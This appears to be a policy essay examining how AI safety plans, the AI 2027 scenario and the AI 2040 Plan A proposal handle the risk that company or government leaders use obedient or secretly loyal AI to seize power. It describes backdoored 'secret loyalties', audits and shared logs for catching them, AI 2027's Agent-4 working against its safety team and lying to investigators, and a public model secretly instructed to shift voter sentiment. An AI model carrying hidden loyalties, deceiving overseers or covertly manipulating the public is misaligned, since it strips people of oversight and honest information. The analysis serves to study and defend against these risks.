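The September accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is the nearest thing to a common plan among the American companies. Its title refers to "super intelligence" because that is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the companies agreed on four layers of control:

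- Controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

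This would help against someone like the chief executive in Kastner's story, because the internal team or the auditor could report a suspension of monitoring directly to the board. The board can dismiss a chief executive, at least in principle. But at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of shareholder votes, so the directors need his support to keep their seats.

However, the controls are not aimed at secret loyalties. An AI that faithfully carries out its chief executive's orders is aligned in the narrow sense, and it could pass tests for alignment and dangerous weapons knowledge while having a secret loyalty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the requirements for outside evaluators as broad. Lamerton and Roger's auditors got their best results with access to training data, but the companies that hire the outside evaluators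 will decide whether to give them that access.

The signatories set no deadlines in September, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

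The president signed the accord, which has no check on a head of government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Department of War's memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair. When reporters asked about enforcement, Trump pointed to the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, all of which answer to the president. The accord would therefore depend on the good faith of the people at the top of the executive branch, though none of this shows that anyone in the administration is planning a power grab.

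Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the audit reports or can impose sanctions. That is a fair complaint about the companies, but if the reports went only to the White House, Congress, the courts and the opposition would not see the results, as with the NSA's reviews of unreleased models. Görgen also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are setting up their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Altman reportedly told employees that the companies would have to do it without the government. In that case, the people who most need to be restrained by the standards would be writing them.

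### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman write that competition "gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding. They therefore want companies to agree on a limit to how much smarter than people AI may become, and to raise that limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

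The limit addresses the danger of distance between AI and people in general. Altman and Brockman's phrase "humanity's control over its own future" doesn't specify which humans have control. If a company chief or a president controlled an AI that stayed within the limit, people would still control AI, but only a few of them would.

Even so, a shared limit could be more useful against power grabs than Altman and Brockman seem to claim. Suppose that companies A and B, from the earlier example of a growing lead, had agreed to stop at the level A reaches in month 6. The gap would never exceed 12 ordinary months, and it would vanish by month 9, when B reaches the same level. A could not turn its short lead into a huge one. Each time the companies raised the limit, A could pull ahead again, but only until it reached the new limit.

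For this to work, the limit has to cover the models companies use internally. If it covered only public models, it would widen the gap between company leaders and everyone else. Rivals would also need a way to check that A had stopped.

A limit on ability does much less to address singular loyalty. Obedient AIs don't have to be brilliant to replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. The US federal government employs roughly two million civilians, and AI well short of superintelligence could eventually do most of their jobs. Two million copies of an ordinarily competent AI, all loyal to the president, would fall within almost any limit that Altman and Brockman might choose, so a plan also has to address how many copies there are and whom they obey.

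### Why the plans leave this gap

Four explanations come up for why plans say so little about domestic leaders, and some have much more evidence than others.

**Misuse by outsiders.** The texts directly support the explanation that people picture misuse as something outsiders do. In Google DeepMind's definition, the developer is the victim of misuse and never the culprit. The White House accord singles out cyber, biological and chemical risks, and Trump talked about agencies that would "nab" bad actors. But this explanation partly describes the gap, and it leaves open why people picture misuse that way. One plausible reason is that safety teams work for company leaders, so they can build a filter that stops a customer from making a pathogen but have no authority to build one that stops their employer.

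There is good evidence that competition weakens safety commitments in general. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about Anthropic's new policy, points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The policy's latest version has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing despite staff worries about security, months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

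But this evidence is about tests that delay a release. Recording what the chief executive asks the AI and showing the record to the board would cause almost no delay. Competition better explains why expensive safeguards, such as independent audits of every training run, are missing than why a document doesn't mention the threat.

The White House wrote the *AI Action Plan*, and a president and the heads of AI companies signed the accord, so both documents came from people whom safeguards against power grabs would have to restrain. Aschenbrenner, like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, was trying to persuade the American national security establishment. All of them therefore had a reason not to lead with the danger from an American president, but it is conjecture that they held back for this reason, because none of them has said so. Judge Lin's ruling in the Anthropic case is some evidence that critics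 risk punishment, but that punishment came in 2026, too late to influence the plans of 2024 and 2025. Amodei also warned about democratic governments even though Anthropic was selling AI to one at the time.

**The appearance of partisanship.** Authors may avoid writing about American presidents for fear of seeming partisan, though this is almost entirely conjecture. A warning about "the president" sounds like a warning about whoever is president, and a plan that half the country reads as an attack on its own candidate may lose any chance of adoption. This would fit the fact that Aschenbrenner writes about dictators and chief executives but not about American presidents. It would also fit Forethought's use of invented leaders and unnamed countries, although invented leaders are also a convenient way to write about the future. Asking authors what they cut from their drafts would test the explanation.

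A simpler explanation is that some authors considered the danger and judged existing checks sufficient. Aschenbrenner says roughly this about the American constitution, so the disagreement with him is about evidence, not courage. An author who thinks armies will keep human soldiers for decades, as Steckler's experience suggests, has little reason to add safeguards against robot soldiers. An author who expects superintelligence within a few years and an obedient robot army soon after, as Aschenbrenner did, has much less excuse for leaving them out.

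## The oversight committee in AI 2027 and its authors' 2026 plan

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes several meetings at which people decide whom superintelligence will obey, a decision most transition plans leave out. The scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI takes over AI research. It has two endings. In one, misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safe and people stay in control, but a series of steps that each look sensible at the time leaves ten to twenty people with power over the AI.

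### How the committee gets its power

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human by September 2027, and the company's safety team suspects that it is working against them. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The White House fears misaligned AI, but it also fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and may have different aims from the country's. It amends an existing contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee that includes both government officials and company leaders. It considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest. Congress has been issuing subpoenas, but the committee is based on a contract between the executive branch and the company.

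The committee must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The safety researchers want to stop. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive feigns neutrality and proposes a compromise that adds some safety training and monitoring but lets OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6 to 4 to continue in the ending where everyone dies and 6 to 4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so two members' votes decide which ending occurs.

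After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them in contradictory lies. The company shuts the model down and builds a weaker one, Safer-1, whose reasoning is in plain English so that people can read it.

OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and the President decides to make up for it with computing power. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to close the advanced AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that nobody stops him because the rival companies' leaders, who could have sued or held out for enormous payments, accept token payments in return for places in the merged project.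 These leaders were the people best able to check what OpenBrain was doing and had the strongest reason to, but now they share its power.

Safer-1 and its successors will follow human orders, but OpenBrain's model specification is vague about whose. It seems to imply a chain of command that ends with the company's leaders. Some members of the new leadership start to fantasise about taking over the world. In a footnote that gives the thoughts they would admit to, an executive thinks that the President may soon order the AI to be loyal to him personally, so it would be best to act first. The President thinks that nobody voted for the chief executive, and that he should reassert democratic authority now and find a longer-term arrangement later. Both dangers are real, because each is considering the kind of power grab that the other fears.

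In AI 2027, nobody who could seize power tries to, and the would-be plotters decide to wait. Some of those who could are decent people. Others fear that their allies or the AI will betray them, and they don't want to deceive the researchers who are saving their lives. Safer-1's readable reasoning also makes a secret loyalty much harder to hide, because a method that catches an AI plotting for itself will also catch it plotting for someone else.

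The committee then writes its own rules. It now has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the companies it absorbed, and five to ten government officials, including the President.

### What the committee's rules prevent

An appendix to *AI 2027* describes the power grabs that the rules would have to prevent. Much of it matches Forethought's account of robot armies, loyal staff and secret loyalties, including the worry that a chief executive could order an obedient AI to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to the executive, probably without breaking any law. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to a boss who rewrites the hiring process to favour loyalists, except that AI can be more reliably loyal than any human hire.

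| Rule | What it prevents | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The full committee must sign off on changes to the model specification | One member rewriting whom the AI obeys | A change that the members want |
| AI should not help with unapproved attempts to change future AI's goals | A leader quietly ordering a secret loyalty | An approved change |
| The committee's formal orders outrank those of any one project leader | A chief executive commanding the AI alone | Anything the committee orders |
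| All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's use of the AI | A member plotting against the others with superhuman help | A plot that the people reading the logs have joined |
| Both major parties get the same AI help in the 2028 election | The committee picking the next president by advising one campaign | Influence on voters outside the campaigns |

The open logs are probably the best of these rules. Under them, even the President can't consult the strongest AI in private, which the chief executive in Kastner's story needs to do. The logs exclude consumers' conversations because, according to a footnote, consumers don't yet have the most powerful models.

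The election rule shows how much a fair outcome depends on who sits on the committee. By March 2028 the committee's AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Some members say a sitting government should be able to ask it which policies people want. Others answer that the same argument applies to every challenger. They settle on equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because anyone on the losing side could go to the press. By September the President's side is much better represented on the committee than the opposition's, and the election stays fair because enough members vote to keep it that way.

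The election isn't entirely fair even though both campaigns have the same AI speechwriter. In May 2028 OpenBrain releases a smaller superhuman model to the public with instructions to improve public sentiment about AI, and according to a footnote, the public doesn't know about the instructions. The Vice President, who is running to succeed the President, was trailing badly in March because voters were angry about AI, but by September he is five points ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the recovery to a peace deal with China, a slower arms build-up and more openness. But a candidate from the administration that oversaw the AI surely also gains when a persuasive model has secret instructions to make voters feel better about AI.

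### When the members agree

Every rule in the table protects committee members from one another. People outside the committee benefit only while the members disagree. The secret instructions to the public model are a small example of what happens when no member objects. The members ask whether there should be safeguards against the committee seeking too much power, but they have more pressing matters to deal with and mostly avoid the question.

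How hard it is to assemble a majority depends on the numbers of executives and officials on the committee, which AI 2027 gives only as ranges. With eight executives and eight officials, neither side can outvote the other, so a group that wants to keep power needs members from both. Such a group would be an alliance between a head of government and an AI company, which nonplus ranks as one of the two largest routes to extreme concentration of power. With five executives and ten officials, the officials alone have a majority. If the President can dismiss them as he can dismiss cabinet members, he controls that majority.

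Requiring the full committee's approval may be a stronger barrier because one honest member could refuse, but a majority might remove that member. Kokotajlo and colleagues think such purges could happen. As a toy example of how far purges might go, suppose that any majority can expel the other members, and that each member cares first about staying on the committee and second about having a larger share of the power.

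- In a group of two, neither is a majority, so both are safe.
- In a group of three, two can expel the third.
- In a group of four, it takes three to expel one. Those three would then be a group of three, and one of them would be next. Nobody can be sure of not being that one, so all four stay.
- Groups of five, six and seven shrink to four, which everyone knows is stable.
- A group of eight is safe, because any majority of it would have five to seven members and would shrink again.

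The next safe size is 16, so a committee of 20 might expel four members and stop there, and a committee of ten might expel two. Real members would have unequal power and would care about more than their own position. Still, the example shows why the fear of being purged can keep a ruling group together without giving it a reason to share power with outsiders.

### Surrender or lock-in

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, diseases are cured and rockets take off, but the distribution of power is bleak. By 2029, even trillionaires have less power than the tiny group that controls the AI. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, which it mostly uses against real crime. Around 2030, the American and Chinese AI systems help overthrow the Chinese Communist Party in a bloodless, drone-assisted coup that they have been planning for years. China then holds elections, and countries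 join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. By then, whoever controls the committee's AI has power over most of the world.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue in another appendix that this arrangement can't last. The committee has the hard power but leaves democratic politics mostly alone, and people will eventually notice and demand the power back. The committee must then give it up or use its AI to subvert democracy. They consider both outcomes plausible but don't assign probabilities.

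The hopeful case depends on the committee being divided. Some members may want power to be widely shared, and if others plot against democracy, these members can alert Congress or the press. Congress couldn't do much against AI that ran the government, industry and the military and was united against it. But with the committee divided, neither side can use all the AI, and Congress regains influence. Wavering members might then prefer to give up power rather than publicly defend the less democratic side. Control could pass from the committee to Congress, which is larger and so more likely to include people who care about outsiders. If some in Congress wanted to keep the power, others might be able to delay until voters could decide at the next election.

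The case for expecting lock-in is partly that some people who reach such a committee have no moral objection to seizing power, and they could purge, overrule or buy off colleagues who do. Others have done illegal or unethical things on the way up, and they fear what superintelligent AIs would find if ordinary people could ask them to investigate. The AI also makes seizing power an easier choice. It might offer a plan with a very low risk of failure and no violence, and elections could still look real because the AI could steer public opinion to whatever the committee wanted.

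Unless there is a leak, I expect the timing to favour lock-in. *AI 2027* suggests that the struggle would probably have played out in 2028, since the AI could foresee all of this. By 2030 the members would already know whether they had a stable hold on power, even if nobody else did. Outsiders would therefore need to act before they could see a reason to. Their main hope would be cheap, honest AI that could help them work out who really ran the country. The committee could restrict access to it, and Kokotajlo and colleagues would count a permanent restriction as subverting democracy.

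### A forecast that resembles the companies' aims

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend the slowdown ending. They first wrote the disastrous ending, which seemed to them most likely to happen. They then returned to the committee's vote and wrote what they thought would most likely leave humans in control from there, including the concentration of power. They endorse the choice to slow down but don't endorse many of the choices that follow. In an appendix, they describe the slowdown ending as muddling through with luck, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

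They add that many people seem to be aiming for something like it, "most notably Anthropic and OpenAI". But in a footnote they suggest that most of the companies are aiming for something closer to the race ending, and expect it to go well because they think the AI won't be misaligned in the first place. They base this on private conversations with people at the leading companies, most of whom didn't think they would need to slow down at all.

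That is weak evidence of what two companies intend, and it dates from 2025. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared limits on AI is at least a plan to slow down together, though it leaves each company's leaders in control of its AI. The similarity is stronger in what the companies have left undecided. Kokotajlo and colleagues asked them to publish their own scenario, even a ten-page one, showing what success would look like.

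The merger in the ending works because five rival companies give up without suing. That now looks too easy, because Anthropic sued the government in 2026 over a much smaller matter than its own closure, and won.

### What the same group recommends

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published the plan it does endorse, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Slowing down alone, as OpenBrain does, remains a fallback. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the group labels it Plan C, behind a deal with China (Plan A) and an attempt to sabotage China's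 projects (Plan B).

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped write the new plan, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones, 98.5% of which the team thinks it could find. The chips go into data centres that both countries can inspect. Private companies still train the AI, but under a shared capability limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. If either country cheats, the other can destroy the cheater's computing power, but would lose its own too.

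Four parts of the plan bear directly on power grabs at home.

**Public access to strong AI.** The plan's early policies include a limit on how far a company's internal models may be ahead of the ones it sells. Under the deal, everyone in the world can use the AI that companies train beneath the shared ceiling. These measures would directly reduce exclusive access. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the main text, argues that people learn far more about a model by using it than by reading test results. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, particularly likes this side of the plan because other safety proposals keep the strongest models for laboratories, governments and chosen partners.

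The group favours a policy it calls total research transparency. Data centres where companies train new models would divide their information into a hidden store and an open one. The hidden store, which no human could look inside, would hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), some of the training data and some settings. The open store would hold everything else, including the code, the researchers' instructions and the AI's written reasoning. Anyone could request material from the open store, and whatever left the building would go into a public database. Data could leave at no more than about one megabyte a second, roughly a long novel's worth of text, to stop people from smuggling out the weights. Anyone could also buy computing time inside, with the same access as the company's own researchers, and experiment on partly trained models.

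The supplement concludes that this "basically kills" the threat of secret loyalties, since American and Chinese monitors would track every step of training and the public would have a record to follow. It mentions xAI and Google as companies that appear to have given their AI hidden agendas, clumsily enough that people noticed. The conclusion seems a little strong, because the system includes a hidden store that no human can read. Lamerton and Roger's auditors did best when they could read the training data, and a plotter would try to put the planted examples in the hidden store. But outsiders could test the model at every stage of its training, and a plotter couldn't easily predict which tests they would run. This would put them in a much better position than the auditors in either Reeves's or Kastner's story.

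**Several companies in several countries.** Once the leader's algorithms are public, the leader can't pull far ahead, and the slower pace gives others time to catch up. In the earlier example of companies A and B, the gap grew because B was always using older research tools than A. Here B would have A's methods almost at once, though not necessarily as many chips. According to the supplement, competition between countries should also protect citizens. If one government used AI to feed its people propaganda, they might be able to turn to another country's AI for the truth. A government could block foreign AI, as some now block foreign websites, but in a democracy this would at least alert people that something was wrong.

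Around 2040, once people are very confident that AI is aligned, governments would hand it what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. Leaders, elected or not, would still make policy, but AI would have the final say over things like nuclear weapons. If someone tried to stage a coup and launch the missiles, the AI would refuse.

This last safeguard arrives late. For several years before 2040, Plan A has millions or billions of copies of AI as capable as the best human experts. Forethought thinks AI at about that level could replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. People don't yet trust the AI during those years, so they keep it in guarded data centres, have other AI monitor it, and make the final decisions themselves. The danger of a power grab is therefore probably greatest while protection against it depends on openness and competition.

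The refusal also depends on the values the AI is given. Alexander expects each country either to give its AI the country's own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. An AI with the values of a one-party state might defend the party against a democratic uprising as firmly as an American AI would defend the Constitution. In a dispute like the one over martial law in South Korea, someone would have to decide beforehand whose interpretation of the constitution the AI should follow. *AI 2027* suggests that military AI could follow its own best interpretation of the law in such a crisis, or stay out of it and leave the matter to human soldiers. Staying out seems the safer default if there are still enough human soldiers to handle the crisis.

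Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A's authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that they estimated in their own analysis that the deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years. If both estimates are right, the chance that the deal happens and holds for a decade is about 2% to 8%.

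### Whether Plan A would concentrate power itself

The most common objection to Plan A about power is that it would move power from companies to governments. Séb Krier, who once worked for the UK government, argues that the worst abuses in history have depended far more on the state than on commerce. Plan A would tap the networks of data centres and let officials shut down most of the computing power used for training. Krier thinks the group designed its inspections to catch countries that break the deal and gave little thought to governments that abuse it.

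*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government already has these powers. It can see into data centres, and the President can commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or cut off its revenue with export controls. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington can already see. A directive in June 2026 supports a good part of this argument, since it led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer on the same day. In the LessWrong discussion of the response, a defender of the plan conceded that it would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this a genuine downside for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

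A more detailed objection came from a pseudonymous critic on LessWrong, who liked the limits on internal models and the openness about training. The critic worried that governments would have physical access to what people type into AI and what it answers, in a world where people use AI to run businesses and plan election campaigns. Plan A does allow some private use, in which the company keeps no record, but only with weaker models and a small share of the chips. Worldwide, it would cap fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip), partly private use at 100 million, and use without such privacy at 100 billion. The plan has an elaborate deterrent against countries that train forbidden models, but nothing comparable against a government that starts reading its citizens' conversations.

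The group's reply to Krier does not answer this objection. The public would see how companies train AI, which makes it harder for leaders to secretly make an AI loyal to them, but governments would also be able to see how the public uses AI, which helps a leader who wants to watch opponents. On the committee in *AI 2027*, shared logs were a good check because every member could read every other member's. An opposition party that used AI in a monitored data centre to plan its campaign would not be able to read the President's logs.

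One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would be even worse under the rival plans, which leave fewer companies and countries with strong AI and let the public see much less. The author also said that Plan A would still work with far more private use and without its ban on new open models. This concession matters because, if the deal doesn't need those restrictions, dropping them would make it safer against a head of government. The author accepted that terrorists might eventually use open models to engineer pandemics, and hoped that better defences would come in time. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander grants that enforcing a rule can do harm beyond the rule itself, as the American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids. But the rules Alexander describes there would require data centres that train AI to publish facts such as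 the size of their training runs, while the critic objected to access to the places where people use AI.

Another reader in that discussion argued more broadly that for any plan that handles AI safely and spreads power, there is a similar plan that also handles AI safely but leaves power with whoever carries it out. The reader argued that governments strong enough to adopt the first plan would always do better for themselves by adopting the second. The same author replied that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments sharing control, some of them real democracies, would be much better than one global dictator.

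The group's supplement to Plan A describes a weaker option than full openness, called filtered transparency, in which American and Chinese auditors see everything and the public gets only edited reports. That would be enough to verify the deal. But the supplement warns that American auditors might overlook a hidden bias that suited their own government, and that Chinese auditors might be too busy to notice it or might not care. It also expects the leading AI companies and much of the executive branch to dislike full openness. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by someone who works at METR, which tests AI models, agrees that openness would make secret loyalties much harder to plant. But it says full openness would be very hard to achieve and expects something more limited, based on outside auditors. The two governments could therefore drop full openness more easily than any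 other part of Plan A, although it does the most to prevent power grabs.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, has raised a problem that thezvi summarises as "dry tinder". The world keeps building chips while the deal holds back AI's abilities, so if the deal breaks, whoever moves first can run an intelligence explosion on far more computing power than exists today, and could gain a much bigger lead. The group relies mainly on each side's ability to destroy the other's chips. That could deter a country from breaking out, if the other side notices in time. It wouldn't deter a president who stayed under the ceiling and used permitted AI to take over at home, because other countries would have no treaty violation to punish.

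The AI Futures Project insists that it does not want to nationalise the companies. A reader who commented on its announcement thought nationalisation was the scenario it had missed. In the plan's story, by 2028 voters are frightened of AI and candidates are competing to offer bolder responses. A government takeover of the companies would be simpler to explain than a treaty with China and more dramatic than any regulation, and the reader doubted that officials who believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The legal authority already exists, as the group pointed out to Krier, and the President in *AI 2027* uses it to merge six companies into one.

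## One national project or several

A national project is frontier AI development that one government runs or directs. A president who merged the leading AI companies would create one. Aschenbrenner wanted a national project, and the AI Futures Project's plan tries to avoid one. Both positions are reasonable, because a merger could make it harder for spies or misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe but easier for a president or a project head to seize power.

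### The case for merging

The most practical reason to merge projects is to prevent theft, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports a 2024 finding by RAND, a research organisation, that it may be impossible to keep weights from a determined state without government help. A single project might have fewer staff, offices and data centres for spies to target than three separate companies, and it would probably get the protection that governments give their most secret programmes.

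A merger would also end the race between American companies, in which a company that stops to fix a safety problem falls behind rivals that carry on. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without fear that the least careful competitor would benefit. Fewer projects would also mean fewer chances of disaster. If three companies each have an independent 5% chance of building AI that escapes control, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. A merger would then reduce the risk as long as the merged project's risk stayed below that.

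Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the organisation calls a rough research note, describes how pooling chips could speed up American AI, increasing the lead over China and leaving more time to slow down later. At the 30-fold yearly rate of overall progress mentioned earlier, three equal companies that pooled all their chips would gain about four months. But if bureaucracy made the merged project a quarter slower, it would lose three months a year, erasing the gain in 16 months.

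There is also the democratic argument that a president, unlike a company's chief executive, answers to voters, Congress and the courts. The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes a left-wing version of it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to oligarchs.

### What a merger would remove

Forethought doubts that these benefits are as large as they look. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Companies also compete to look responsible, by examining each other's systems and publishing safety research. China might respond to an American merger by merging its own projects or trying to slow the United States, for instance with a blockade of Taiwan. Politicians who had merged the companies to beat China might also find it harder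 to justify a pause, even with a longer lead.

The security benefit is also uncertain, because a single project would be a more tempting target and might face serious attacks earlier. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying and would have an even stronger motive to steal from a single project.

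The effect of a merger on power is clearer. A company's rivals have the expertise to notice that its models are biased towards their developer, and a reason to say so. Rivals also push the company to sell its best models, since it loses customers if it keeps them back. Merging the companies removes both pressures, making it easier to hide a secret loyalty in a model and to keep exclusive access to the strongest AI. A merger also brings the project closer to the government because, as Forethought observes, a president can be much more involved in one project than in five.

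A national project would probably be classified, which would make it harder to check from outside, and the executive branch largely decides who gets clearance. Harry Truman was vice-president for almost three months during the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but he learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) warns that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray, and AI does differ from the bomb because people already use AI companies' models every day. But the public would not see a classified project's newest models, which matter most for a power grab.

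As safeguards, a merged project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought objects that a company has to sell good products to survive, while a monopoly would do so only if policy required it, and a powerful project might ignore the policy.

Forethought's strongest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that merging would be good. Its best guess is that merging is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to reduce that chance. But they would still have to show that merging reduces the chance of catastrophe, which Forethought doubts.

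### Who could dismiss the project's head

Forethought also thinks the difference between a good and a bad national project matters more than whether there is one. A lot depends on who chooses the person in charge and who can remove them.

| Form | Who appoints the head | Who can dismiss them | Hardest attacker to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with an oversight board | Each company's directors | The directors. The government can threaten to end the contract | A company chief who controls the directors |
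| Forced merger | The surviving company's directors, in practice with the president's approval | The directors on paper, and the president in practice | A president allied with the company chief |
| Full public ownership | The president, probably with the Senate's consent | The president. Congress can impeach the head or cut the funding | The president |
| International consortium | Member governments, by vote | Member governments, if enough of them agree | The country with the most votes |

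The first form changes least, and the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* begins this way. A president could then force a merger without buying anything. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Defense Production Act might let the executive direct the computing power needed to train frontier models to one project, which would in effect ban everyone else from training them. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. After such a merger, the directors might still have the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but they would be very unlikely to keep one the president wanted removed.

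If a project head like Forethought's fictional Dr. Reeves began plotting a power grab, a president who found out in time could dismiss them. Public ownership makes dismissal easier, but it doesn't stop a president from appointing an ally to run the project and dismissing anyone who objects.

In an international consortium, no single leader needs the power to choose or dismiss the project's head. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, the council of member states needs a two-thirds majority to appoint or dismiss the director-general. This rule makes a partisan head hard to install but also hard to remove, since any country with more than a third of the votes could protect its own candidate. If a simple majority were enough and one country held most of the votes, that country's government would control the project almost as fully as if it owned it. Forethought's *What an international project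 to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty, though Forethought published the paper as unfinished work that its author doesn't plan to continue. A US president could also withdraw from a treaty or seize data centres on American soil, so the location of the computers matters as much as the votes.

### Safety features for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to merge and asks how a merged project could be safer. The seven features in the paper are channels for reporting danger, rules for pausing, a board, independent auditing, a division for geopolitical planning, research on verifying treaties, and limits on automated research. They are mainly meant to prevent AI from escaping control or being misused. Hastings-Woodhouse writes in a footnote that the concentration of power is beyond the paper's scope but deserves serious consideration.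 Even so, several of the features would make a power grab harder.

The board would do the most to prevent a power grab. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or forbid the training of larger models and their use for research. The suggested template is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. A team would need a supermajority of the board to train a new model or connect it to new systems. If that meant four votes out of five, one party's members could not grant approval alone.

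The paper limits the board to technical safety, however, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. The wider policy establishment would decide how to use the AI. If a president ordered the project to run surveillance on the opposition, the board could truthfully report that the model was safe but would have no authority over the order.

The reporting channels would help as long as people still worked on the project. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take their case to a three-person panel outside their chain of command, anonymously through a surrogate if they wished. Any technician could halt a training run, but more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. The president could order an immediate halt, but the board would have the final say on restarting. This division is sensible because the power to stop AI is much less useful to a would-be dictator than the power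 to direct it.

The limits on automated research deal most directly with secret loyalties, though Hastings-Woodhouse proposes them for another reason. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, so the paper recommends a hard limit on the acceleration. This limit would also keep human researchers involved, and they might notice a leader planting a secret loyalty.

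Only the planning division deals explicitly with an "internal coup", an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. It would prepare for this and other crises, including the theft of model weights. The paper suggests emergency shutdowns or military intervention in response. The military could be a good defence against a project head if it did not depend on the project's AI. But the paper suggests housing the division in the Department of Defense, so the president's own subordinates would be responsible for a plan against the president. The paper also doesn't say who could dismiss the head of the project.

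A president could also remove the auditors. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, and existing inspectors general can subpoena records and report to Congress. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose appointment rules the paper offers as another model for the board. Overseers whom a president can remove are therefore a much stronger safeguard against a project head than against the president.

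### The danger of leaving it to companies

Leaving AI development to several companies also has serious dangers. The people who run them decide what values their AI has, who gets the strongest models and how fast to move, and voters cannot remove them. Forethought's preference for several projects would be hard to defend if the likely alternative to a national project were one company that pulled far ahead and answered to nobody.

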